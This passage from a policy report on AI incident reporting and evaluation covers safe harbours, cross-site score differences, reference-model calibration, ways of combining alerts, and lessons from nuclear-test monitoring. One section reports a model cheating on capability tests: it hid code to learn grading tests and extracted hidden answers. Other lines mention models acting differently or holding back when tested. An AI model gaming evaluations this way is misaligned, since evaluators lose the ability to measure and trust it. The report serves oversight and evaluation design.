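Separating the body that receives reports from the enforcers would be difficult in Washington today. The Super Intelligence Force is designing the federal reporting system, and its members include Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. Shortly after AI companies signed the White House accord, the FTC laid the groundwork for legal action against them over product safety. The Justice Department's task force is also the department's main point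 of contact with the Super Intelligence Force. Even Croxton and colleagues would have let their hub share incidents with the Justice Department and the FTC, while taking steps to limit retribution against companies that came forward.

Anonymity is harder to achieve in AI than in aviation. There are many thousands of airline pilots, so a report from one of them is hard to trace once names are removed. There are only a handful of leading AI developers, and Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that readers might identify one from the tests it ran. They propose removing names only from the versions that go to other developers and outside experts, and giving trusted government bodies the full report.

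Aviation's voluntary reporting system also depends on an independent agency that is required to investigate accidents. A pilot cannot keep a crash quiet by reporting it to NASA. The United States has no equivalent for AI, so a voluntary scheme would have to collect both small and serious warnings.

### Safe harbours and the risk of shielding negligence

A *safe harbour* protects a company from some legal consequences if it meets certain conditions, such as reporting early and honestly. Kolt and colleagues propose one, modelled on environmental and financial regulation, for liability from taking part in a reporting system. They would combine it with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage candid, early reports.

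In November the Super Intelligence Force supported liability relief, but accounts differ on who would benefit. Shorouk News, citing Bloomberg, said that officials had urged agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months so that AI companies would report them. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* described relief from enforcement for companies whose defences AI had overwhelmed. CNA likewise mentioned operators of critical infrastructure. Relief for victims could lead to more reports of attacks, but it would not give a developer more reason to report an attack that its own agent had caused.

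The main objection to a safe harbour is that it can protect a careless company from the people it has harmed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) treats liability for severe harm, with "no blanket safe harbor", as the backstop for a federal system of AI oversight. The threat of liability also gives developers a reason to prevent incidents. Suppose an incident would cost a developer $60 million, and $5 million of safeguards would cut the chance of one from 20% to 10%. The safeguards would save $6 million on average, so they are worth buying. If a safe harbour halved the cost of an incident, they would save only $3 million, and the developer would do better financially to skip them and report promptly when something went wrong.

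A narrower safe harbour could stop courts and regulators from using a report against the developer that filed it, while still letting victims sue over the conduct with other evidence. Victims may never get enough of that evidence to bring a case if the developer holds all the logs, so the developer would also have to preserve the logs and hand them over when a court asked.

The objection to a safe harbour is strongest for incidents with victims, which outsiders are most likely to discover anyway. Near misses and capability findings have no victims to compensate, and a developer can usually hide them. A safe harbour for these reports would therefore do the public little harm, and it would bring in the warnings that a network is otherwise least likely to receive.

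## Data quality at each site and across sites

Even a site that reports promptly and honestly can send the central body a misleading number. A test score depends on how the site ran the test as well as on the model, so two sites can carefully test the same model and still disagree about whether it has reached an alert threshold.

### Why two sites get different scores

Sites may have tested different versions of a model, or tested it with different safeguards. A score for a version from halfway through training may not hold for the one the developer releases. A model that refuses a hacking task fails it, even if it has the skill to succeed. A test with the safeguards on therefore shows roughly what an ordinary user could get out of the model, while a test with them off shows what it could do for someone who had stolen its weights or found a way round the safeguards. Both results are useful,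 but a central body that compares one with the other will draw the wrong conclusion.

Sites also give models different amounts of help. Each site chooses the tools, writes the prompts and limits how many tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads and writes) the model may use. The GPT-4 Turbo example from Barnett and Thiergart shows how much a score can rise with better tools.

The number of attempts a site allows can change its result. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task each time it tries, a site that allows one attempt will usually record a failure. A site that allows ten attempts and counts any success will record a success 89% of the time. The one-attempt rule better represents an attacker whom defenders would catch after a single failure, while the ten-attempt rule better represents one who can keep trying unnoticed.

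Sites may grade the same answer differently because some use a program that looks for an exact match, some use people, and some use another AI model. Errors in the tasks also affect scores. A missing file can make a task harder for every model, and an answer left where the model can find it makes the task easier. Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

### GPT-5.6 Sol: 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270

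In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. OpenAI supplied the final version of the model and a "railfree" version, apparently without the usual safeguards.

Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

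METR calculated the time horizon in three ways. The last column applies the 24-hour alert threshold from the earlier example, in which the danger threshold was 40 hours.

| How cheating counts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval | Alert at 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Not at all, because METR discards the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
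| As a success | More than 270 hours | Not given | Yes |

Sol would not set off the alert under METR's standard rule, but it would already be past the danger threshold under either of the others. Its rank among models also changes. At 11.3 hours, Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* pointed out, while at 270 hours it would be far ahead of both.

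Counting cheating as failure limits the measurement to honest work, but it treats a model that took a shortcut as if it could not have finished the task properly. If it could have, the site will miss a real danger. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for skills it has not shown, since finding the answer to a 20-hour task does not show that it can do 20 hours of work. Still, the ability to find hidden answers would be useful in a cyberattack. Discarding the attempts avoids both mistakes, but it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

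METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Even under the standard rule, the interval includes the 24-hour threshold, so the test cannot show whether Sol is above or below it. According to The Decoder, only five of the test's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more. A site that set its alert at 24 hours would be relying heavily on those five.

METR believes that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so two sites could see different amounts of cheating and get different time horizons even if they apply the same rule.

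METR nevertheless concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models, and that it did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but part of the evidence came from OpenAI, which developed the model. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it did not change its conclusions because of this review, although OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions that depended on confidential information.

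### What joint tests have found

The international network of public AI institutes has run three joint exercises to improve methods for testing advanced AI systems. The institutes of Singapore and South Korea ran another in 2026.

| Exercise | Models | Languages | Subject | Who ran the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama-3.1 405B | Mainly English, with 14 languages in one test | School maths, reading and general knowledge | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore |
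| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | 10 | Harmful requests and jailbreaks | Singapore, with separate runs by Japan and Australia |
| July 2025 | Two unnamed models for leaks and fraud, two for hacking | 9 for leaks and fraud | Agents | Singapore for leaks and fraud; United Kingdom, Australia and the EU for hacking |
| June 2026 | Three unnamed models | Not stated | Agents that handle private data | Singapore and South Korea |

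The date for the third exercise is the date the network published its results, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

In the first exercise, the institutes found an error that none of them would probably have noticed alone. On the maths problems, Singapore's institute gave Llama a score of 89.9%, the British institute 94.8% and the American one 96.4%, although the Singaporean and American teams had used the same eight worked examples in their prompts. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes how the three teams shared their code and read through the model's answers together. They traced the gap to limits on answer length and to the software that extracted the final answer. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

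Scores on the reading test differed because the teams used different elicitation methods, meaning they prompted the model differently. The British team gave the model basic instructions and got a score of 73.3. The Singaporean team added four examples and got 77.5. The American team told the model to reason step by step, spent extra time improving the prompt and got 82.7. Nobody had made a mistake, so the teams could not close the gap by correcting code. Sites have to agree on how much effort to put into elicitation, or report results for several levels of effort.

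Later exercises found problems with AI judges. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how staff from the institutes checked a judge model's verdicts on answers to harmful requests. They disagreed with the judge on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15% in Telugu. The judge often accepted answers that began with a warning and then gave the harmful information. In the third exercise, two judge models disagreed with people about 23% and 28% of the time on average, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*.

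The judge models were usually too lenient, which makes missed warnings more likely. If every site uses the same judge, all their results will be wrong in the same direction and their agreement will look like confirmation.

Human graders can also differ for good reasons; for example, the same answer could be unsafe in one country and harmless in another. One request in the second exercise involved copying T. S. Eliot's poem "The Waste Land", which the testers meant as a breach of copyright. The Canadian institute, which handled the Cantonese tests, noted that the poem had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016.

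The hacking tests in the third exercise gave more reassuring results. Three institutes agreed on common settings and then changed one at a time. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, found that removing a single tool or changing the prompt had no significant effect. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million hardly helped, even though one model had reached the limit in about 81% of its failed attempts at the harder set of tasks. The models were fairly weak, however, and UK AISI warns that a more capable one might make better use of the extra tokens.

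Repeated attempts mattered more. On the easier set of 79 tasks, one model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 57% of the tasks, and the other model for 49%. Two sites that each ran every task once could easily have got different scores. The models also ran into faults in the test environment on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. They could still have solved those tasks in other ways, but the faults may have lowered their scores.

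Sites can also make mistakes when they write up their results. Seah and colleagues report that a higher *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, reduced Model E's success but not Model F's. UK AISI's summary of the same exercise swaps the two models.

### Two test systems for the same tasks

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes the Singaporean and Korean exercise. The two institutes together designed 12 everyday tasks, such as welcoming a new employee or handling a refund, in which an agent could leak private information. Each institute built its own system for running the tasks, but both used the same three models, the same judge and ten runs of each task per model.

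Singapore's system used simulated or local tools, while Korea's used some live ones, including a real workspace on the messaging service Slack. Singapore's system stopped an agent after 60 steps, and Korea's after 150 messages. Korea's system also required the agent to call a special tool to ask the user a question.

Despite these differences, most results were close. The institutes compared three models on two sets of six tasks, giving six pairs of scores for the share of runs that were both fully correct and fully safe. Five of the six pairs were less than five percentage points apart. In the sixth, one model scored 58.3% in Singapore and 35.0% in Korea. It was almost perfectly safe in both systems, so the gap came from how often it did the job correctly. An alarm set to go off whenever an agent scored below 50% would have gone off in Korea but not in Singapore.

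A gap that large would arise by chance in about one comparison in 100. With six comparisons, the chance of at least one such gap is about 6%. The difference between the systems is therefore probably real, but the exercise doesn't prove it.

Like METR, the institutes had to decide how to treat runs that were hard to count. Singapore's system cut off 17 of the 180 runs on the Korean tasks, and the institutes left them out of the results. One model completed 65% of its remaining runs correctly in Singapore, compared with 50% in Korea. Counting its eight unfinished runs in Singapore as failures would have lowered its score there to 57% and removed more than half the gap.

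An agent that fails early may look safe because it never gets the chance to leak anything. The institutes therefore marked a safety check as "not applicable" if the agent had not reached the relevant step. For the same model and tasks, 19.1% of safety checks were marked this way in Korea and 2.5% in Singapore. Reporting only the share of checks passed would have hidden this difference.

In another 2026 exercise, the Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge, participants from 14 Asia-Pacific countries tested AI applications for data leaks in English and regional languages. The challenge report found inconsistent security and inadequate protection across languages, according to a summary on Singapore AISI's website, where it appears alongside the institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

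### How much of the difference comes from the sites

A comparison trial can show how far sites differ for reasons other than chance. In this invented example, five sites test the same model on 100 tasks each and get scores of 40%, 46%, 52%, 55% and 62%. The average is 51%. To find the variance between the scores, take each score's distance from the average, square it, add up the squares and divide by one less than the number of sites:

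(121 + 25 + 1 + 16 + 121) ÷ 4 = 71

Some of this variance is sampling error, because a model that succeeds about half the time will do better on some sets of 100 attempts than on others. The sampling variance is about 51 × 49 ÷ 100, or 25. The remaining 46, nearly two thirds of the total, comes from differences between the sites. If the sites were identical, scores would vary this much only about 2% of the time. But with only five sites, the estimate of 46 is rough.

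The model reaches an alert threshold of 50% at only three of the five sites, so whether the central body receives a warning depends on which site tests the model. Even if a model averaged 55% across many such sites, a single site would have more than a one-in-four chance of scoring it below 50%.

Running more tasks would not help much. If each site used 400 tasks, the sampling variance would fall from 25 to about 6, but the variance between sites would stay at 46. The standard deviation of the scores would fall only from 8.4 points to 7.2. The sites first need to deal with the differences in their methods.

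### Shared reference models

Laboratories that measure physical quantities check their instruments against a shared standard. AI sites could do the same by all testing a *reference model* whose score the network has agreed on. The difference between a site's result and the agreed score shows how much the site's method tends to overstate or understate what a model can do. *Calibration* means correcting for that difference or, preferably, finding and removing its cause.

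Suppose the five sites also test a reference model with an agreed score of 45%. They run the tasks many times, so chance has little effect on these results.

| Site | New model | Reference model | Site's error | New model, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 38% | −7 | 47% |
| B | 46% | 38% | −7 | 53% |
| C | 52% | 52% | +7 | 45% |
| D | 55% | 43% | −2 | 57% |
| E | 62% | 54% | +9 | 53% |

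The variance of the corrected scores is 24, about what chance alone would produce. The alert still fires at only three sites, and not the same three as before, because the model's score is so close to the threshold. Now it makes sense to run more tasks. With 400 tasks at each site, the standard error of each score would fall from about 5 points to 2.5.

The reference model should have open weights, so that every site can keep an identical copy and the developer cannot change it. The first joint exercise used an open model, but the institutes acknowledged that at least two of the tests in the exercise were probably too easy. A reference model that scores close to 100% is of little use, because a site that overstates the model's ability can report a score only slightly higher than the correct one. A network would therefore need several reference models of different strengths, and would have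 to replace them as AI improved.

Calibration also assumes that a site's error is about the same for every model. But in the third joint exercise, Model E reached the token limit in about 81% of its failed attempts on the harder tasks, while Model F did so in only 19%. A strict limit might therefore affect one model much more than another, and a correction based on Model F would then be wrong for Model E.

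A well-behaved reference model would not have revealed the problem with GPT-5.6 Sol either, because two sites could get identical scores for a model that never cheats and still count Sol's cheating in opposite ways. To catch such differences, the network could send every site the same recorded test runs to grade, including some with cheating. Australia, Japan and Korea did something similar in the third exercise when they checked Singapore's grading of the English tasks.

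Sites can all be wrong even after calibration. If the agreed score for the reference model comes from a test with poor elicitation, calibration will make every site underestimate new models by a similar amount. The network should base the agreed score on the best elicitation that any site has achieved.

### Incidents gathered from the news

Some monitors collect incidents from public sources instead of running tests. The OECD uses software to find news stories about harm from AI and group them into incidents. The nonprofit AI Incident Database relies more on people. Members of the public submit reports, and editors check them and link those that describe the same incident. Neither depends on developers' cooperation, so both can pick up events that a company has not reported.

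Hundreds of outlets may cover the same event, so a monitor that collects news stories may count it more than once. If a monitor collects 300 stories about 20 incidents and its software mistakenly lists 2% of the stories as new incidents, it will show 26 incidents instead of 20. If half the stories are about one famous break-in, about three of the six extra entries will be copies of it, so the errors exaggerate whatever the press covers most. Software can also make the opposite mistake and merge two separate events at the same company.

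Editors have to decide what counts as one incident. A monitor could reasonably list the 20 visa applications from Anthropic's model as one incident or as 20, but its totals would mean little if it switched between the two.

News coverage also gives a distorted picture of which incidents happen. Journalists are more likely to write about well-known companies and events with visible victims, and they rarely hear about near misses. A rise in stories may only reflect growing public interest in AI. Stories can also appear long after the incident, so a monitor that used the date of publication would put the false tip to the Philadelphia police months too late.

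Comparing two monitors' lists can give a rough estimate of how many incidents both missed. If one lists 60 incidents, the other lists 50, and 30 appear on both, the second monitor has found half of the first one's incidents. If it also found half of all incidents, its 50 would imply a total of about 100. The two lists together contain 80, so both monitors would have missed about 20. This estimate assumes that the monitors find incidents independently. If both rely on the same newspapers, they will miss the same incidents, and the true total will be higher than the estimate.

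News stories also seldom include details an investigator needs, such as the model's exact version, instructions and safeguards. Without the instructions, a monitor often cannot tell a control incident from an attack by someone who tricked the agent.

A central body should therefore be wary of using these monitors to measure trends. They are more useful for checking whether developers have left something out. If a monitor lists an event that no site has reported, the central body can ask the developer about it. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that developers set up channels for affected outsiders to report control incidents, and the central body could use the same channels.

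### The minimum record

In 2026 the international network completed its first guidance for outside evaluators. It covers settings, scoring, elicitation and logs, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The problems in the joint exercises and the METR case suggest minimum requirements for reporting a capability finding.

| Item | What the site should record |
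|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, date of the test and whether safeguards were on |
| Set-up | Tools, prompts and the software that ran the model |
| Effort | Limits on tokens and time, number of attempts, and work spent on elicitation |
| Tasks | Name and version of the test, number of tasks and known faults |
| Grading | Scoring rule, who or what graded the answers, and how often people disagreed with an AI judge |
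| Problem cases | Suspected cheating, unfinished runs and anything left out of the score |
| Result | Score and margin of error, under each rule that would change whether the alert fires |
| Calibration | The site's latest score for the reference model |
| Independence | Who paid for the test and who could change or block the report |

An incident report needs different details:

- when the event happened, when the site discovered it and when it sent the report
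- the version of the model, its task and its instructions
- what the model did, and which safeguards failed or stopped it
- which people and systems it affected
- where the site keeps the logs and other evidence
- a reference number that links all reports of the same event

Some of this information could help an attacker. In a post that UK AISI summarises, Canada's AI Safety Institute argues that evaluators should be open about the purpose and methods of a test but hold back sensitive details, such as successful jailbreaks or test questions on weapons. A site could put these details in a separate part of the report that only the central body can read.

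A site may not have every detail when it first raises an alarm, especially after an incident. It should mark the missing items as unknown and send the report anyway, then fill them in as it learns more. If it leaves an item blank, the central body cannot tell whether the site forgot to check, found nothing or chose not to answer.

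## Combining reports from several sites

When several sites test the same model, some may raise an alarm while others do not, so the central body needs a rule for turning their reports into one decision. The simplest rule is to raise the alarm when at least *k* of the *n* sites have done so.

### Counting votes

Suppose five sites test every model. Each site has a sensitivity of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, and their errors are independent, so a mistake at one site does not make a mistake at another more likely. The last two columns show the results for 1,000 models, ten of which are dangerous. All the figures are invented.

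| Alarms required | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Dangers missed out of 10 | False alarms out of 990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 41% | 0.02 | 405 |
| 2 | 96.9% | 8.1% | 0.3 | 81 |
| 3 | 83.7% | 0.9% | 1.6 | 8 |
| 4 | 52.8% | 0.05% | 4.7 | 0.5 |

Requiring two alarms instead of one avoids about 325 false alarms and misses about 0.3 more dangers. This is worthwhile unless a missed danger is more than about 1,100 times as harmful as a false alarm. Requiring three avoids another 72 false alarms but misses 1.3 more dangers, so the break-even ratio drops to about 55. If a missed danger is 50 times as harmful as a false alarm, the central body should wait for three alarms, though two would be almost as good. Requiring a fourth would avoid only eight more false alarms and miss three more dangers.

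Voting can reduce both kinds of error, which moving the threshold of a single test cannot do. When the five-site network requires two alarms, it catches more dangers and raises fewer false alarms than any one of its sites. Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias (1987), in *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems*, found that three or more sensors can together outperform the most reliable of them. Two equal sites cannot reduce both errors by voting. Requiring only one alarm raises their sensitivity to 91% but also raises their false-alarm rate to 19%, while requiring both lowers the false-alarm rate to 1% but also lowers sensitivity to 49%.

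### Giving better sites more weight

Counting votes makes no distinction between a careful site and a careless one. Chair and Varshney (1986), in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, worked out the best way to combine yes-or-no reports from detectors of different quality. Each report earns points according to how much more likely it is when the danger is real than when it is not:

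- An alarm adds log(sensitivity ÷ false-alarm rate).
- A silence adds log((1 − sensitivity) ÷ (1 − false-alarm rate)), which is below zero for any useful site.

The central body adds up the points and raises the alarm if the total reaches the alarm threshold. This threshold depends on the base rate and the harm done by each kind of error. If the base rate is 1% and a missed warning is 50 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is log(99 ÷ 50), or 0.68, using natural logarithms.

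Suppose that one good site and two poor ones test a model.

| Site | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Points for an alarm | Points for a silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 90% | 2% | +3.81 | −2.28 |
| Poor | 60% | 30% | +0.69 | −0.56 |

If only the good site raises an alarm, the total is 3.81 − 0.56 − 0.56, or 2.69, which raises the probability of danger from 1% to 13%, and the central body should raise the alarm. If both poor sites raise an alarm and the good one does not, the total is 0.69 + 0.69 − 2.28, or −0.90, and the probability falls to 0.4%. A majority vote would lead to the opposite decision in both cases.

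If all sites are equally reliable, the weighted rule amounts to counting votes. Otherwise, the central body needs to know how reliable each site is. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) says the rule requires each sensor's performance, the base rate and the harm each kind of error would do. If the last two are unknown, the central body can set a limit on false alarms and catch as many dangers as possible within it. If the sites' sensitivities are unknown, it can count alarms, as *Energy-efficient Decision Fusion for Distributed Detection in Wireless Sensor Networks* (2018) describes for sensors at an unknown distance from their target.

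The weighted rule makes the best use of yes-or-no reports, but such reports can leave out most of what the sites know, as *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (2026) also notes. In the earlier bell-curve illustration, harmless systems scored 50 on average and dangerous ones 70. If the alert threshold were 65 and five sites each gave a model a score of 64, none would send an alert. With a base rate of 1% and independent errors across sites, the probability of danger would be about one in 25,000 given only the absence of alerts, but 36% given the five scores. Sites should therefore send their scores as well as their verdicts. Even a rough grade of confidence helps. Thomopoulos and colleagues found that a few extra bits of information about quality brought performance close to that of a centre with all the data.

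### When every site makes the same mistake

Suppose that in one dangerous case out of five, every site misses the danger for the same reason, and that in the rest the sites perform as before. If one alarm is enough, the network catches 0.8 × 99.8%, or about 80%, of real dangers. Adding more sites cannot raise its sensitivity above 80%.

The shared failure also makes silence less reassuring. If the sites' errors were independent, silence from five sites would lower the probability of danger from 10% to 0.05%. With the shared failure, it would lower the probability only to about 4%.

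False alarms can have a shared cause too. Suppose 2% of harmless models set off all five sites, perhaps because the answers to a common test leaked into their training data. If 1% of models are dangerous and there are no other shared errors, five alarms out of five mean only an 8% chance of danger, compared with 99% with independent errors. Exactly three alarms out of five are stronger evidence, with a 28% chance of danger, because the shared cause would have set off all five.

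Sites can make the same errors if they use the same tests, AI judge or tools, or work under the same access terms. For example, a developer may give every evaluator the same restricted version of a model and the same short deadline. A model that holds back in tests can also lead every site to underestimate its abilities.

In principle, the central body can correct for errors that sites share. *Optimal data fusion of correlated local decisions in multiple sensor detection systems* (1992) extends Chair and Varshney's rule to detectors whose errors are correlated. But the extended rule requires a figure for how strongly errors are correlated in every pair, trio and larger group of sites. Five sites form 26 such groups, and each group needs one figure for dangerous models and another for harmless ones, which makes 52 in all. The central body would have to observe a great many dangerous models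 before it could estimate these figures.

A more practical remedy is to add a different kind of site. Suppose a sixth site has a sensitivity of only 50% but does not share the others' blind spot. It catches half of the dangers that all the others miss, which raises the network's sensitivity from 80% to 90%. If its false-alarm rate is also 10%, the network's false-alarm rate rises from 41% to 47%. The sixth site might monitor how people use released models, or study a model's internal workings instead of its answers.

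### Adding up weak signs over time

A central body can also combine reports that arrive one after another. The *cumulative sum* (CUSUM) rule, which factories use to notice when a machine drifts out of adjustment, keeps a running score:

new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + points for the latest report)

The points are the same logarithms as in the weighted rule, and the central body raises the alarm when the score reaches a chosen level. The score never falls below zero, so a long quiet period cannot push it so low that the alarm comes late when a danger appears.

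Suppose a site with a sensitivity of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10% reports once a week. An alarm adds 1.95 points to the score and a silence subtracts 1.10, rounded to 2 and 1. If the site reports silence, alarm, silence, alarm and alarm, the weekly scores are 0, 2, 1, 3 and 5. With an alarm level of 4, the central body raises the alarm in the fifth week.

A higher alarm level makes false alarms rarer but delays real ones. The table gives averages for this invented site when its score starts at zero.

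| Alarm level | Time between false alarms | Delay in noticing a real danger |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (any single alarm) | 10 weeks | 1.4 weeks |
| 4 | 2 years | 3.4 weeks |
| 6 | 15 years | 5.3 weeks |
| 8 | 100 years | 7.2 weeks |

Each two-point increase adds about two weeks of delay and makes false alarms about seven to ten times rarer. This is worthwhile if defenders have months of lead time, but not if they have only days.

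These averages assume that errors are independent from week to week. A site that repeats the same faulty test on the same model will make the same mistake every week, and the score will reach even the highest level in the table within four weeks. The central body should therefore add points only for new evidence, such as results from different tasks or a new version of the model.

### What silence is worth

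In all these rules, a site's silence lowers the estimated probability of danger. That makes sense only if the site has tested the model and found nothing. Suppose two of the five equal sites raise an alarm and the base rate is 1%. The probability of danger is 1.8% if the other three tested the model and found nothing, but 33% if they never tested it. The central body receives the same two reports in both cases, but at the 2% threshold it should raise the alarm only if the other three sites never tested the model.

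Sites need to send *negative reports*, which record tests that found nothing. A negative report needs the same details as any other report, especially how much effort the site put into testing, because finding nothing in an afternoon is weaker evidence than finding nothing in a month. It should also distinguish a clean result from an inconclusive one.

Incident-reporting laws do not produce negative reports, since a developer with no incident has nothing to send. The EU code's release reports and California's risk summaries come closer to doing so, but neither requires anything from outside evaluators.

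### How the nuclear-test monitoring network does it

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna has combined reports from distant sites for more than 25 years. Its network monitors for nuclear explosions using seismic waves, underwater sound, very low-pitched sound in the air and radioactive material. Because the methods are so different, a problem that affects one is less likely to affect the rest. CTBTO (2026) reported on 17 February that 307 of the 337 planned facilities were certified.

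The stations send their data to a central body, the organisation's International Data Centre. Software there looks for signals at different stations that could have come from the same event. It produces three automatic lists of events, the first after about an hour and the last after about six. Analysts then review the last list, rejecting false events, correcting real ones and adding events the software missed, according to Wang, Bittner and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis and Insights on Manually Added Events by IDC Analysts*.

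The centre counts stations and weights their measurements. An event enters the analysts' full list if at least three seismic stations, two infrasound stations or two underwater stations recorded it. The stricter official bulletin requires three primary stations and a total weight above 4.6, or 4.5 according to *Influence of Event Definition Criteria (EDC) on IDC SHI products* (2025). Abdelrahman's study of earthquakes around the Arabian Peninsula lists some of the weights. When the main wave reaches an array of sensors, its arrival time counts for 1.0, and its direction and slowness (a measure of speed) count for 0.4 each. Three arrays with all three measurements would total 5.4, enough to pass, but would fail with only their arrival times, which total 3.0.

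The analysts change the automatic lists a great deal. In *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness*, Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues (2026) examined 587,407 events from the first automatic list between 2013 and 2023 and found that only 41.6% matched an event analysts had confirmed. Alamneh, Qorbani Chegeni and colleagues write that analysts reject events from the last list because some of the detections are invalid or because fewer than three seismic stations recorded the event.

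The software also misses many real events. Wang and colleagues found that analysts added 167,966 events between January 2010 and November 2022, about 36 a day. These made up 27% of the analysts' full list, or 36% under a different method of matching events. *Evaluating the Contribution of Scanning Processes*, by Ali and Alamneh, estimates that analysts add about 17% of the events in the stricter official bulletin by searching the recordings. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) estimates that only about 60% of events in the official bulletin start from the last automatic list, which implies that analysts add a much larger share. These estimates count different things, but they all show that the automatic lists would be seriously incomplete without human review.

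Most of the missed events are small, but not all. Eight seismic stations detected a magnitude 4.4 event in the South American region, which the software included in its first automatic list but not its last. It had misidentified the type of wave at nearly every station, so it could not fit the signals together. A central body has to recognise which reports are about the same event before it can count votes. Two AI sites that use different names for the same skill could cause a similar failure.

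In the nuclear network, stations that detect nothing can also help identify false events. The software ignores these stations when it builds an event, but analysts ask whether they should have detected the event if it were real. Cohen and colleagues built a statistical filter that takes this into account and treats stations that were out of service differently from those that were working but detected nothing. With the filter set to keep 95% of real events, adding information about which stations did and did not detect each event raised the share of false events it rejected from 34.6% to 59.2%. At that setting it would still discard one real event in 20, so it is safer to use it to sort events for analysts than to replace them.

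The final filter deliberately excludes an event's location, although location would have helped to predict which events were real. A state planning a secret test could exploit a filter that was more likely to discard events from certain places. An AI network that gave less weight to alarms about trusted developers would have a similar weakness.

### A signal at one station

Requiring reports from a minimum number of sites makes it hard to settle disputes about weak signals. In February 2026, the US government accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020, which China denied. The US evidence included a magnitude 2.75 event recorded in Kazakhstan. A State Department official saw "very little possibility" that this was anything but an explosion, according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*. Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian organisation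 that monitors nuclear tests, replied that the signal was weak and came from a single station, so he could neither confirm nor deny a test.

The CTBTO said its network had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart, but that it could not determine their cause from this data alone. The network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events were far below that level.

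Kitov searched three days of recordings from the region with a more sensitive method, which looks for signals that resemble those of past events. He found 30 possible events where the official bulletin listed one. Most occurred during working hours, which suggests mining, but analysts have not checked them.

### Why AI is harder

The CTBTO can test its methods against events that are known to have happened. Its network detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests, according to an earlier CTBTO (2026) statement. Earthquakes constantly provide more test cases. *25 Years of Seismic, Hydroacoustic, and Infrasound Data Analysis at the CTBTO*, by Qorbani, Wang and colleagues, counts about 945,000 events in the analysts' full list between June 1999 and May 2023. The centre can use such records to calculate how often each station detects an event of a given size at a given distance. When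 Wang and colleagues studied the missing South American event, they could compare it with 4,845 earlier events from the same area.

A site can estimate its false-alarm rate by testing old, weak AI models that everyone agrees are harmless, but it cannot estimate its sensitivity that way because no one has a comparable list of models known to be dangerous. *Decision Fusion with Unknown Sensor Detection Probability* (2013) describes a similar problem in sensor engineering. A sensor's false-alarm rate depends on its threshold and background noise, while its chance of detecting an event depends on an event nobody has seen yet. Calibrating sites against a shared model makes their scores comparable, but it does not show how often they would miss a real danger.

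One way around the problem is to judge each site by how often it agrees with the others, as *Adaptive fusion by reinforcement learning for distributed detection systems* proposes for detectors. This is risky for AI because sites are likely to share errors. If four sites miss a danger for the same reason and the fifth detects it, the method will count the fifth site's correct warning as a false alarm and give that site less weight next time. It might be better for a developer to secretly train a hidden skill into some test models and see which sites find it. This would give the network known events to judge sites by, although planted skills might be easier or harder to find than skills that arise in normal training.

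The CTBTO also has better grounds for treating its stations' errors as independent than an AI network does. Cohen and colleagues argue that the event's properties and the stations' locations explain most of the connection between the stations' detections. Earthquakes do not change their behaviour when observed, as some AI models do. Seismic stations also send their recordings to the centre, so analysts can check them for faint signals that the software missed. An AI site may send only its conclusions, and the developer often keeps the logs.

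The main obstacle to using voting rules for AI is that there are often too few sites. Before release, perhaps only the developer and one or two outside groups can test a model. Even OpenAI's four embedded assessors are mostly studying different questions, so their findings cannot confirm one another the way readings from four seismic stations can. If a central body required three matching alarms, it would reject almost every early warning about an unreleased model. It should therefore accept a confidential report from a single site, and use the voting rules only where several sites have tested for the same danger.

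## From report to action: triage, confirmation and escalation

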